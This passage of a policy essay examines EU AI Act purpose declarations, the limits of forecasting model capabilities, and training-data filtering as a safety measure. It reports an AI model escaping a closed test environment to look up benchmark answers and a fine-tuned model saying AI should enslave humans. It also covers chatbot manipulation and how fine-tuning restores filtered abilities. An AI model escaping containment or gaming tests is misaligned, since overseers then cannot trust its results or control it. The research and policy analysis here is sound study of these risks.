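If an insurance company fine-tunes the medium model on 10 billion tokens of insurance correspondence, the fine-tuning takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The European Commission would treat the company as the provider of a new model only if it used more than a third of the original computation. That threshold is 2.1 × 10²³ operations, 500 times what the company used. The Commission expects few modifications to meet it at present. The Commission quotes general EU product guidance under which a change to a product's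 "original performance, purpose or type" may create a new product, but its own test for models covers only changes in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Chapter V doesn't require the company to tell anyone that it has given the model an entirely new purpose, although the company has to comply with the high-risk rules if it then sells a system for pricing health insurance.

According to EUbusiness, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The July 2026 amendments left the threshold at 10²⁵. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain are concerned that providers trigger the most demanding duties by declaring themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation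 and test results.

### Products presented as good for everything

Chapter V covers general-purpose models. A chatbot or office assistant built on one is an AI system, so its provider must also assess whether the system's intended purpose makes it high-risk. Until recently, a provider could reasonably think that a product with no particular purpose had no high-risk purpose.

The European Commission rejects that conclusion in the draft classification guidelines it published on 19 May 2026. If a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable, and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This applies especially when the system is capable of such uses and the provider could reasonably expect them. These materials include the manual, contracts, usage policies and advertising.

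If a company advertises an office assistant as "help with any task, for every team", the assistant is a high-risk system under the draft, because it can rank CVs competently and anyone can foresee that personnel departments will ask it to. Forbidding recruitment uses in the terms of service does not change this if the company's website still carries a customer story about faster hiring. The law firm William Fry expects that contract clauses will not protect providers of general-purpose systems and workplace "copilots" unless the providers back them up in practice. To avoid the high-risk classification, the company would have to forbid recruitment uses everywhere, drop the customer story, and stop its sales staff from pitching the product to recruiters.

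The alternative is to accept high-risk status, which would be very hard for a general-purpose product. The provider would need tests and thresholds suited to recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and every other listed use, and data representative of the people involved in each. Most providers will surely prefer to exclude those high-risk uses.

The legal basis for the rule is open to challenge. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and treats foreseeable misuse as outside that purpose, whereas the draft uses foreseeability to help decide what the purpose includes. Article 25 also mentions general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until somebody changes their purpose, so the legislators evidently expected that some would not be high-risk at first. In the Commission's favour, a provider that advertises a product for any task has, on a literal reading, specified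 recruitment as one of its uses. The rule is also consistent with Article 25 if providers can avoid high-risk status by properly excluding the listed uses. A court could accept this reasoning for the office assistant but decline to apply it to a company that merely said little about its product.

Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 and promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published them.

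If the rule stays in the final version, it will bring back a form of purpose declaration for finished products. It closely resembles the Council's abandoned Article 4c, which also let a provider avoid the high-risk duties by excluding high-risk uses. The Commission's condition is easier to check because an authority can compare the terms of service with the advertising, without having to establish what the provider privately expected. However, the draft's general principles include no equivalent of the Council's duty to act against misuse that the provider discovers.

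The Commission's draft also handles vagueness better than data protection law, where the CNIL accepts an open-ended list of functions. The draft gives providers a reason to be specific, because the uses that a vague description fails to exclude may bring the strictest duties.

The declaration would still come after training, and it would cover only excluded uses in the Act's high-risk categories. It would not restrict a company that publishes weights without building a product around them. It also would not prevent an employer from pasting CVs into the assistant, although Article 25 could make the employer responsible as the provider if it set the assistant up as a recruitment tool.

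Large developers that sell their own chatbots will have one main supervisor for both the model and the chatbot. Recital 31 of the Digital Omnibus on AI states that the AI Office, which already oversees the models, should generally also have exclusive authority over systems that the same company or group builds on them. The AI Office could then compare the intended uses in a developer's model documentation with the claims in its chatbot advertising and ask about any differences.

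## Can developers know before training what a model will be able to do?

The CNIL asks the developer of a general model to list the capabilities it can "reasonably foresee", and the European Commission asks a developer that disputes its model's systemic-risk label to forecast the model's test scores. Both requests assume that developers can predict some of a model's capabilities. Before training, a developer can forecast fairly accurately how well a model will predict text on average. Forecasting whether it will pass a particular exam or break into a particular server is much harder, and a binding declaration of capabilities would have to cover abilities like these.

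### Forecasting the overall error

Pretraining reduces an error called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and better models have lower losses.

Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights and text. Researchers call a formula for that curve a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind fitted a widely used one in 2022:

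L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict language perfectly.

For a model with 7 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.183 + 0.084 = 1.957. With 400 billion weights and the same text, it gives 1.69 + 0.046 + 0.084 = 1.820. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, a measure regulators could use. The smaller model's perplexity is about 7.1, so predicting the next token is about as hard for it as choosing among seven equally likely options. The larger model's perplexity is about 6.2, equivalent to about six options, and training it takes 57 times as much computation.

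A developer can do this calculation before training the model. It would fit its own constants using small trial runs, because DeepMind's constants reflect DeepMind's text and model design, and both examples use far more text than DeepMind did. But a drop in perplexity from 7.1 to 6.2 doesn't show whether the larger model can draft a contract.

### From error to a particular task

Researchers have tried to extend the forecast to individual tasks. According to Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a task score y in the best case follows y = a·e^(cx) + b, where x is the prediction error and a, b and c are constants fitted on smaller models. They reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found this kind of smooth improvement in only 18 (39%). In the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to interpret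 or showed no trend.

Small changes in the set-up also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues found that changing this text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better for the same task.

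They reused results from two existing projects and say that better techniques may overcome the difficulty. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a more hopeful finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who showed that loss does track ability when the training data stay the same, even if the model's size and design change. This helps developers that repeat an old recipe on a larger scale, but most developers change their data between models and can rely on it much less.

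### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote that large models have predictable loss but surprising particular abilities. One example was three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, a developer can't predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from smaller models.

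Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage caused by the scoring. All-or-nothing scores such as exact match can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake spoils the answer. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and then 99%, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and then 90%. Someone who looked only at final answers would see little progress for a long time and then a sudden improvement.

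*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) shows the effect in real models. Of the nineteen models tested, those trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations scored near zero on a Korean reasoning test, and those trained with more scored much higher. A regression fitted only to the smaller models correctly predicted how the larger ones would do on every step except the last, a simple division. The researchers suspect that errors accumulated across the steps.

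The mirage explanation is incomplete. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) concluded that some abilities appear once the loss falls below a tipping point, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes its finding that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". According to the 2026 summary in *Small-Scale Experiments*, better metrics remove only some of the irregularity.

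Even if the mirage view is right, it only partly helps a developer write a declaration. The developer can often predict an ability by scoring the intermediate steps of a task, but only if it has already thought of the task and broken it into steps. Customers, meanwhile, care whether the model completes the whole task. A program that is 90% of the way to a working cyberattack, for example, does no damage until it is finished.

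### Forecasts of particular abilities in 2025 and 2026

The most successful recent method needs a model that already exists. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) feed an expert's worked solution through a model and record, among other things, how highly the model ranks each next token that the expert wrote. They tried to predict how 18 models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights, would rank on six hard tests in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. A combination of the new measures gave a rank correlation with the true order of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text. The method also used early snapshots of a model in training to forecast its later accuracy across an 18-fold increase in computation, with about half the usual error.

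Patel and colleagues also used very small models, with 4 to 90 million weights, to rank 25 text collections by how well each would train a model with a billion weights. A developer can do this before the main run, at a tiny fraction of its cost. But the ranking doesn't show what the resulting model can do, which a declaration would need to state.

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had GPT-5 predict test results from a written description of the test and of the model that took it. Its predictions were off by an average of 14.7 points for 767 results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 points for 1,523 results from 2025. A model forecast to score 60 could therefore easily score 45 or 75. GPT-5 did better at predicting which of two closely matched results would be higher.

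*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (November 2026) is more discouraging. Researchers gave leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the early part of a training run and asked them to predict the rest. None consistently beat simply repeating the last score. Adding the full context of the run raised GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 27%. Replacing the run's settings with those of a run on a different task made no measurable difference, so the models got nothing useful from the settings, which are most of what a developer knows before training. Laboratories may do better with their private training curves, which these models did not have.

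Forecasts can also predict abilities that never appear. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) evaluated predictors trained on results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. The predictors often overestimated scores and predicted emergent abilities that the models did not have. A developer that relied on such a predictor would have overstated its model's abilities in its declaration.

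### Abilities that arrive after training

A declaration based on a correct forecast can still become false without another pretraining run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions or to suit people's preferences can shift its test scores substantially, so models with similar pretraining computation vary a great deal. Much of this fine-tuning seems to draw out abilities that pretraining had already produced. The paper therefore estimates an upper boundary, the level that the best models reach for a given amount of computation. A declaration could likewise state how good a model might become after skilled fine-tuning, which is more useful to a regulator than one expected score.

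A change in prompting can also reduce error. In the GPT-5 forecasting study, a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, had an average error of 22.5 points on the 2025 results, which fell to 19.6 when it was prompted to reason explicitly before answering.

Tools and scaffolds, the software that lets a model run programs, check results and try again, can let a model succeed at a task it would otherwise fail. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report results on ExploitBench, a test that gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. An exploit is a working attack that uses such a flaw. In the standard set-up, only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing on the target. One other model on the public scoreboard did so for two of the 41 flaws, but only inside a proprietary scaffold. A developer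 that had tested that model only in the standard set-up could have declared in good faith that it couldn't do this.

### Narrow training that changes conduct elsewhere

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves in areas the new data didn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time when asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

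*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear in control experiments where the examples contained secure code, or where the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls it robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, and reports that the kind of misconduct depends on the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice give harmful recommendations. But in a replication reported in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment that held up across repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 open-weight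 models, mostly among the largest. Part of the disagreement may come from this strict standard, which would exclude an effect that appears in one run but not the next.

The cause is also unsettled. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) aims to show, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, that training on insecure code wears away the model's earlier safety training. *Follow the Gradient* describes the work of other researchers, who think that different kinds of narrow training converge on the same general "misaligned" pattern inside the model because it fits the data more easily than a narrow one would.

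If a software company fine-tunes a coding model on its own careless code and still uses it for coding, it has kept to the declared purpose. A few thousand examples are far too few for the European Commission to treat the company as the provider of a new model. A list of capabilities would not have helped anyone predict the problem, because the fine-tuning changes how often the model behaves badly, and the original could presumably have produced the same sentences. With results as mixed as 2 out of 12, the company can find out whether its version behaves badly only by testing it.

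### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale, largely because of its skill at hacking. The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes this skill to "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" means that the model carries out long tasks on its own. A separate page, Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, calls the skill "a direct result of that broader capability", since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws.

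Neither page states whether the training included security exercises, but *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it did not. That fits Anthropic's explanation, though outsiders can't inspect the training data. If the article is right, a developer could have declared "software development" as the purpose, trained for nothing else, and still ended up with a model that can attack browsers.

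Anthropic had some warning of how capable Mythos Preview would be. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities, and that the company held a 24-hour safety review before giving staff access to an early version on 24 February. The company describes the leap in hacking ability as something it found through testing. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time in a formal version of the test. The test left out Firefox's outer defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. But on ExploitGym, a broader test with 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times within a two-hour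 limit, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times.

An outsider could have predicted from the trend that models' cyber capabilities would improve, but not when they would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses the group's index of about fifteen security tests to estimate that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. Someone extending that trend would have expected this level around November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. An error of seven months matters because it is a long time for patching the world's browsers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* similarly describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

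Even after training, it is hard to say exactly which abilities are new. Epoch AI is confident that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a gain in building exploits, but not that it was a gain in finding flaws, because Anthropic's programme also paid for a great deal of searching. In the heavily audited code of curl, a tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

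Measuring the model's abilities also required harder tests. The model solved every challenge Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a standard hacking test, and Cheng and colleagues say that no public exploit test was hard enough when the model came out. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared over the following weeks. If a law had required Anthropic to name its tests and danger thresholds before training, the company would probably have named tests on which the model then got full marks. Those results would have shown that the model had passed the thresholds, but not by how much. Testing halfway through training wouldn't have shown how capable the finished model would be either, because Epoch AI found that an early version was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the one partners received in April was much stronger.

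Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines hundreds of tests, also rose faster with this model. The recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. The company attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, and a developer can hardly declare the effect of an advance before anyone has made it.

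The model's permitted use changed because of the tests. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview a general-purpose model, but the partners' terms allow them to use it only for cybersecurity. A strict rule binding a model to the purpose declared before training could have hindered this change. If Anthropic had declared "coding assistant", it might have needed new permission to let partners search their software for security flaws, which was probably the model's most useful application that month. But reviewing that request would also have given a public authority a say in who received the model.

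### Declaring a "coding assistant"

Suppose a developer plans a large language model, intends to sell it to programmers, and has to list its abilities before training. It knows what its previous model could do. Some entries are easy, and others depend on facts that don't exist yet:

| Ability | Could the developer declare it? |
|---|---|
| Writing, explaining, translating and debugging code | Yes. This is the purpose. |
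| Finding security flaws | Yes. A flaw is a kind of bug, and earlier models found them. |
| Writing malicious software | Yes. It takes the same skills as writing ordinary software. |
| Drafting letters, or ranking job applications | Yes, if the model learns from general text as well as code. |
| Turning a flaw into a working attack without help | As a possibility. The success rate could be 1% or 72%. |
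| Tasks that need a scaffold nobody has written yet | No, except as a general warning |
| Changes in conduct after a customer's fine-tuning | No, except as a general warning |

The entries about security and job applications follow from the data and the skill, and have little to do with what the developer wants. A list made before training is therefore useful as a warning.

A developer can honestly commit to what it controls. Before training, it can state which uses it will sell the model for, which customers and uses it will refuse, where its training text will come from, and which text it will leave out. It can also state how much computation it plans to use, which the largest developers already have to estimate for the European Commission. It can add the model's expected loss, with a margin of error. It is less able to commit to its fine-tuning data, since it will choose some of that data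 in response to faults it finds in the trained model.

Developers can learn a model's scores, success rates and conduct only by testing the finished model, and each result holds only for the version, the tools and the date of the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Before training, a developer could therefore promise to test for dangerous abilities, to write harder tests if the model passes the existing ones too easily, and to repeat the tests after any significant fine-tuning or new tool. An authority can fine a developer that skips a promised test. If it fined developers for every ability they failed to predict, they would protect themselves by listing everything they could think of, and the list would be as uninformative as the "etc." at the end of the CNIL's model sentences.

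## Does training a model for a limited purpose make it safer?

A developer can't promise what a model will be able to do, but it does choose the training data and objectives. In purpose-bound training, the developer picks data and objectives that teach the abilities the purpose needs, and tries to avoid teaching others. If this works, customers can't misuse the missing abilities, a thief who copies the weights doesn't get them, and the model can't use them by mistake.

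Most developers of language models pretrain on nearly everything and then teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous abilities stay in the weights, so a cleverly worded request may still elicit them, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier research that removing an ability from a pretrained model is extremely hard.

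"Narrow" can mean several things. The hospital with the depression model could announce that the model is only for diagnosis, train it only on psychiatric recordings, or let only its own clinics run it, and it could do any one of these without the others. Only the choice of recordings affects what the model can do, because the announcement and the access rule don't change its weights. People who argue that declared uses would make AI safer often fail to distinguish these meanings.

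### The arguments for narrow AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler made an influential case for bounded systems. He expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, rather than the single agent with its own goals that many writers had pictured. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Together they could do almost anything people wanted, including building new services, without any single system having to pursue long-term aims. A translation service is finished when it has translated the text, so it has no reason to seek power.

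Drexler thought that the broad knowledge of the world needed for good translation could be safe in a system with a bounded task. His argument therefore supports limiting a model's tasks but gives little support for limiting its training data. It also deals mainly with systems that might pursue goals of their own, and applies much less to the risk that a customer orders something harmful.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers a system that lacks any one of these a tool. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at that task but can do nothing else and doesn't act on its own. Aguirre wants governments to ban systems that combine all three properties,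 impose stricter liability for systems that come close, and cap training computation at 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, made a similar case for "tool AI" in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*. He thinks controllable tools could deliver most of what people hope for from AI, such as new medicines and fewer car crashes.

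Many of these benefits don't require a general autonomous agent. But a customer can fairly easily add autonomy to a finished model by connecting it to a browser and letting it run. Generality and skill come mostly from training. A government that wanted to keep autonomy, generality and skill from being combined would therefore have to consider training, even if its main worry was autonomy.

The data protection version of purpose limitation has little effect on what a model can do. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would bar the insurer from using the hospital's depression model, but the model could still score applicants. Purpose limitation does reduce how much personal data goes into training, and so how much a thief could extract from the weights. Otherwise, its protection depends on people obeying the rule.

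### Removing a subject from the training text

Experiments on narrow data have mostly tested data filtering, a modest form of purpose-bound training. The developer builds a general language model but removes one dangerous subject from the training data. This is much easier than collecting only the data needed for a stated purpose.

The best-known study is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for some models. For the others, they removed documents related to dangerous biology, using a list of suspicious terms and, in one version, a small classifier that rechecked some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents used in the main stage of training. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than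 1% of the computation spent on training.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

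Fine-tuning did not easily restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly broke those earlier safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is not much fine-tuning in absolute terms, and that anyone able to do that much could cheaply do more. They suspect that finding good data would be harder.

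Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it's given. The filtered models answered well when the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt. An additional safeguard, applied after training, helped with this, but no defence survived a combination of attacks. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, has since warned companies against treating filtering as a robust solution for models with public weights. Aggressive filtering may work for a while, he wrote, but "it won't hold up as model capabilities improve". A more capable model can do more with a document it has never seen.

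Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Filtering reduced the score on questions related to such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. But the model trained on unfiltered text already scored poorly, so the experiment mostly shows that a filter can remove part of a small amount of knowledge. Scores on general knowledge, programming and prose did not drop significantly. The team left fine-tuning to later work.

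Chen and colleagues also found it hard to choose a filter. Of six methods, a large model working from written instructions was best at recognising harmful test documents. But when they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Language models had written the test documents, which may not have resembled real web pages. A developer could truthfully declare "we filtered out weapons information" even if the filter had not reduced the model's knowledge of weapons.

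### Filtering single words

Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. A news story about a war may include two sentences about a disease, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole story. Their filter hides only the words about the disease, or prevents the model from learning from them. They didn't have the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving the related subject of biology.

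The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest one trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not suffer, although token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores.

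Fine-tuning could still restore the medical ability. For the largest models, this took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Filtering makes larger models worse at the removed subject, but as the models grew, restoring the ability took a smaller fraction of the compute used in the original training. The largest of these models is far smaller than today's commercial ones, and nobody knows how far either trend continues.

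Filtering training data does much worse at preventing bad conduct than at keeping out knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text without toxic material and found them not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than ordinary models. They suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain a biological technique, and that these come from a small share of documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help criminals needs no special knowledge. If they are right, a company can use filtering to keep a chatbot from learning virology, but not to make it always polite. Narrow fine-tuning can even make conduct worse in unrelated areas, as the experiments with insecure code showed.

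### Biological models without viruses

Some developers have used the same approach in released biological models. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published Evo 2 with its weights in 2025. The model was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. As intended, Evo 2 handles those viruses poorly, but it is still useful for bacteria, human genes and the viruses that infect bacteria.

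This is closer to real purpose-bound training, because the developers chose both the kind of data and the gap in it. The gap is not permanent, since anyone can download the weights and fine-tune the model. Black and colleagues showed in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) that fine-tuning could restore some of the missing ability, though the restored model was only modestly better than chance on one task relevant to misuse. That is reassuring about this model, but less so about a larger successor. The gap also affects legitimate users, because a laboratory working on influenza vaccines gets little help from a model that was not trained on the influenza genome.

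### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering on a commercial model with nearly three trillion weights, because it said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, while trying to keep its general programming skills.

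Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, so outsiders can see what they achieved. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival model with public weights | 85.7% |
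| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing what Moonshot regarded as hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still gained 48 percentage points on its predecessor, compared with 57 without the cuts, so about five-sixths of its improvement in hacking came from the remaining training. This agrees with Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, which attributed that model's skill at attacking software to its general programming skill.

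Moonshot did achieve its stated aim, at least on this test. DeepSeek's model was already available and scored higher than the filtered K3.1 Pro, while the unfiltered version would have scored higher than DeepSeek's. But a limit based on what others have published rises whenever someone publishes a stronger model, and the filtered model still had an 81% success rate. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had found that its predecessor, K3, was better at exploiting software flaws than any earlier model with public weights in its comparison. K3 had also shown that a model can use such skills when nobody intends it to. Constantin writes that in August it escaped from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

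The experiment doesn't quite test what O'Brien's team did. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training after pretraining. The cuts presumably applied to this additional training, so they could not remove what K3 had already learned. A model pretrained without security material might have scored lower, but it would still have read a lot of ordinary code, and a programmer who understands how software works already knows much of what an attacker needs. Biology may be easier to filter, because a model that has never read about a particular virus can't work out its properties from general principles.

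### Danger within the model's own field

Training a model on only one subject doesn't prevent misuse of that subject. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how researchers at a small American company used their drug-design software to propose poisons. The software included a model that predicted whether a molecule would be toxic, so that chemists could avoid it. In under six hours, the software suggested 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and new compounds that it predicted would be more poisonous. Nobody made any of them, and making a usable weapon would take much more than a prediction of toxicity.

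The company could hardly have prevented this by filtering its training data, because predicting which molecules are poisonous requires the same data as designing poisons. It would have accurately declared the software's intended use as "predicting toxicity to help design safer drugs". The software was also very narrow, with no general knowledge or autonomy.

The hospital's depression model is a milder example. Even if it were trained only on psychiatric recordings, it could still serve the insurer, because the insurer and the psychiatrist want the same estimate. Narrow training data help when the unwanted use requires different knowledge from the intended one. Otherwise, the unwanted use can be prevented only by controlling who uses the model and for what purpose.

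### A narrow product on a general model

Many products that look narrow contain a general model. In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in California had a chatbot on its website that used OpenAI's technology to answer customers' questions about cars. Visitors got it to write computer code, and one persuaded it to "agree" to sell him a new car for a dollar. The dealer had in effect declared a purpose, but the underlying model still had the general abilities it had learned in pretraining.

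Fine-tuning a general model for a narrow job usually doesn't remove its other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues open with a passage from an earlier study that compares fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. If a company fine-tunes a general model on its parcel complaints, the model probably retains its knowledge of chemistry.

A company can make a narrower model from a general one through distillation. It first suppresses the unwanted knowledge in the general model, then trains a new model from scratch on the general model's outputs. Rathi and Radford report that a 2025 study used this method to make a model that matched one trained only on harmless data. The largest models in that study had about 500 million weights, fewer than a tenth as many as those in *Deep Ignorance*, so it is early to call this a solution for commercial chatbots.

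Restricting who can use a model does reduce risk if the developer keeps the weights private. Claude Mythos Preview kept all its abilities, but few people outside Anthropic could use them. This protection ends if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. After that, the only protection left comes from what the model never learned.

### What defenders and ordinary users lose

The material Moonshot removed is also useful to people who protect software. Moonshot argues that models with public weights help organisations inspect and secure their own systems, including old ones that get little attention. A small hospital trust that runs fifteen-year-old software and can't send its code to an outside company gets a model that is somewhat worse at proving that a flaw matters, while attackers can use DeepSeek's. The loss of 9.5 points is small, but removing enough to make hacking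 difficult would harm defenders much more.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it yields one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer that wanted to offer advanced virology only to a vetted biosecurity laboratory would have to train two models, which is too expensive for models as large as the leading ones.

AE Studio and Anthropic have tested an alternative that adds removable groups of artificial neurons to the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the training program reaches a text about virology, it freezes the general weights and updates only the virology group. The developer can later delete that group or leave it in for trusted users. One training run with four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language) produced a model with sixteen configurations.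 Deleting a group worked about as well as filtering out its subject from the start, and was about as hard to reverse by fine-tuning. These results held for models of 50 million to 5 billion weights.

The method would suit a scheme of declared uses fairly well, since a laboratory could state its purpose and receive the configuration for it. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Anthropic has not applied the method to any of its commercial models and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The Kimi results suggest that hacking is one of these.

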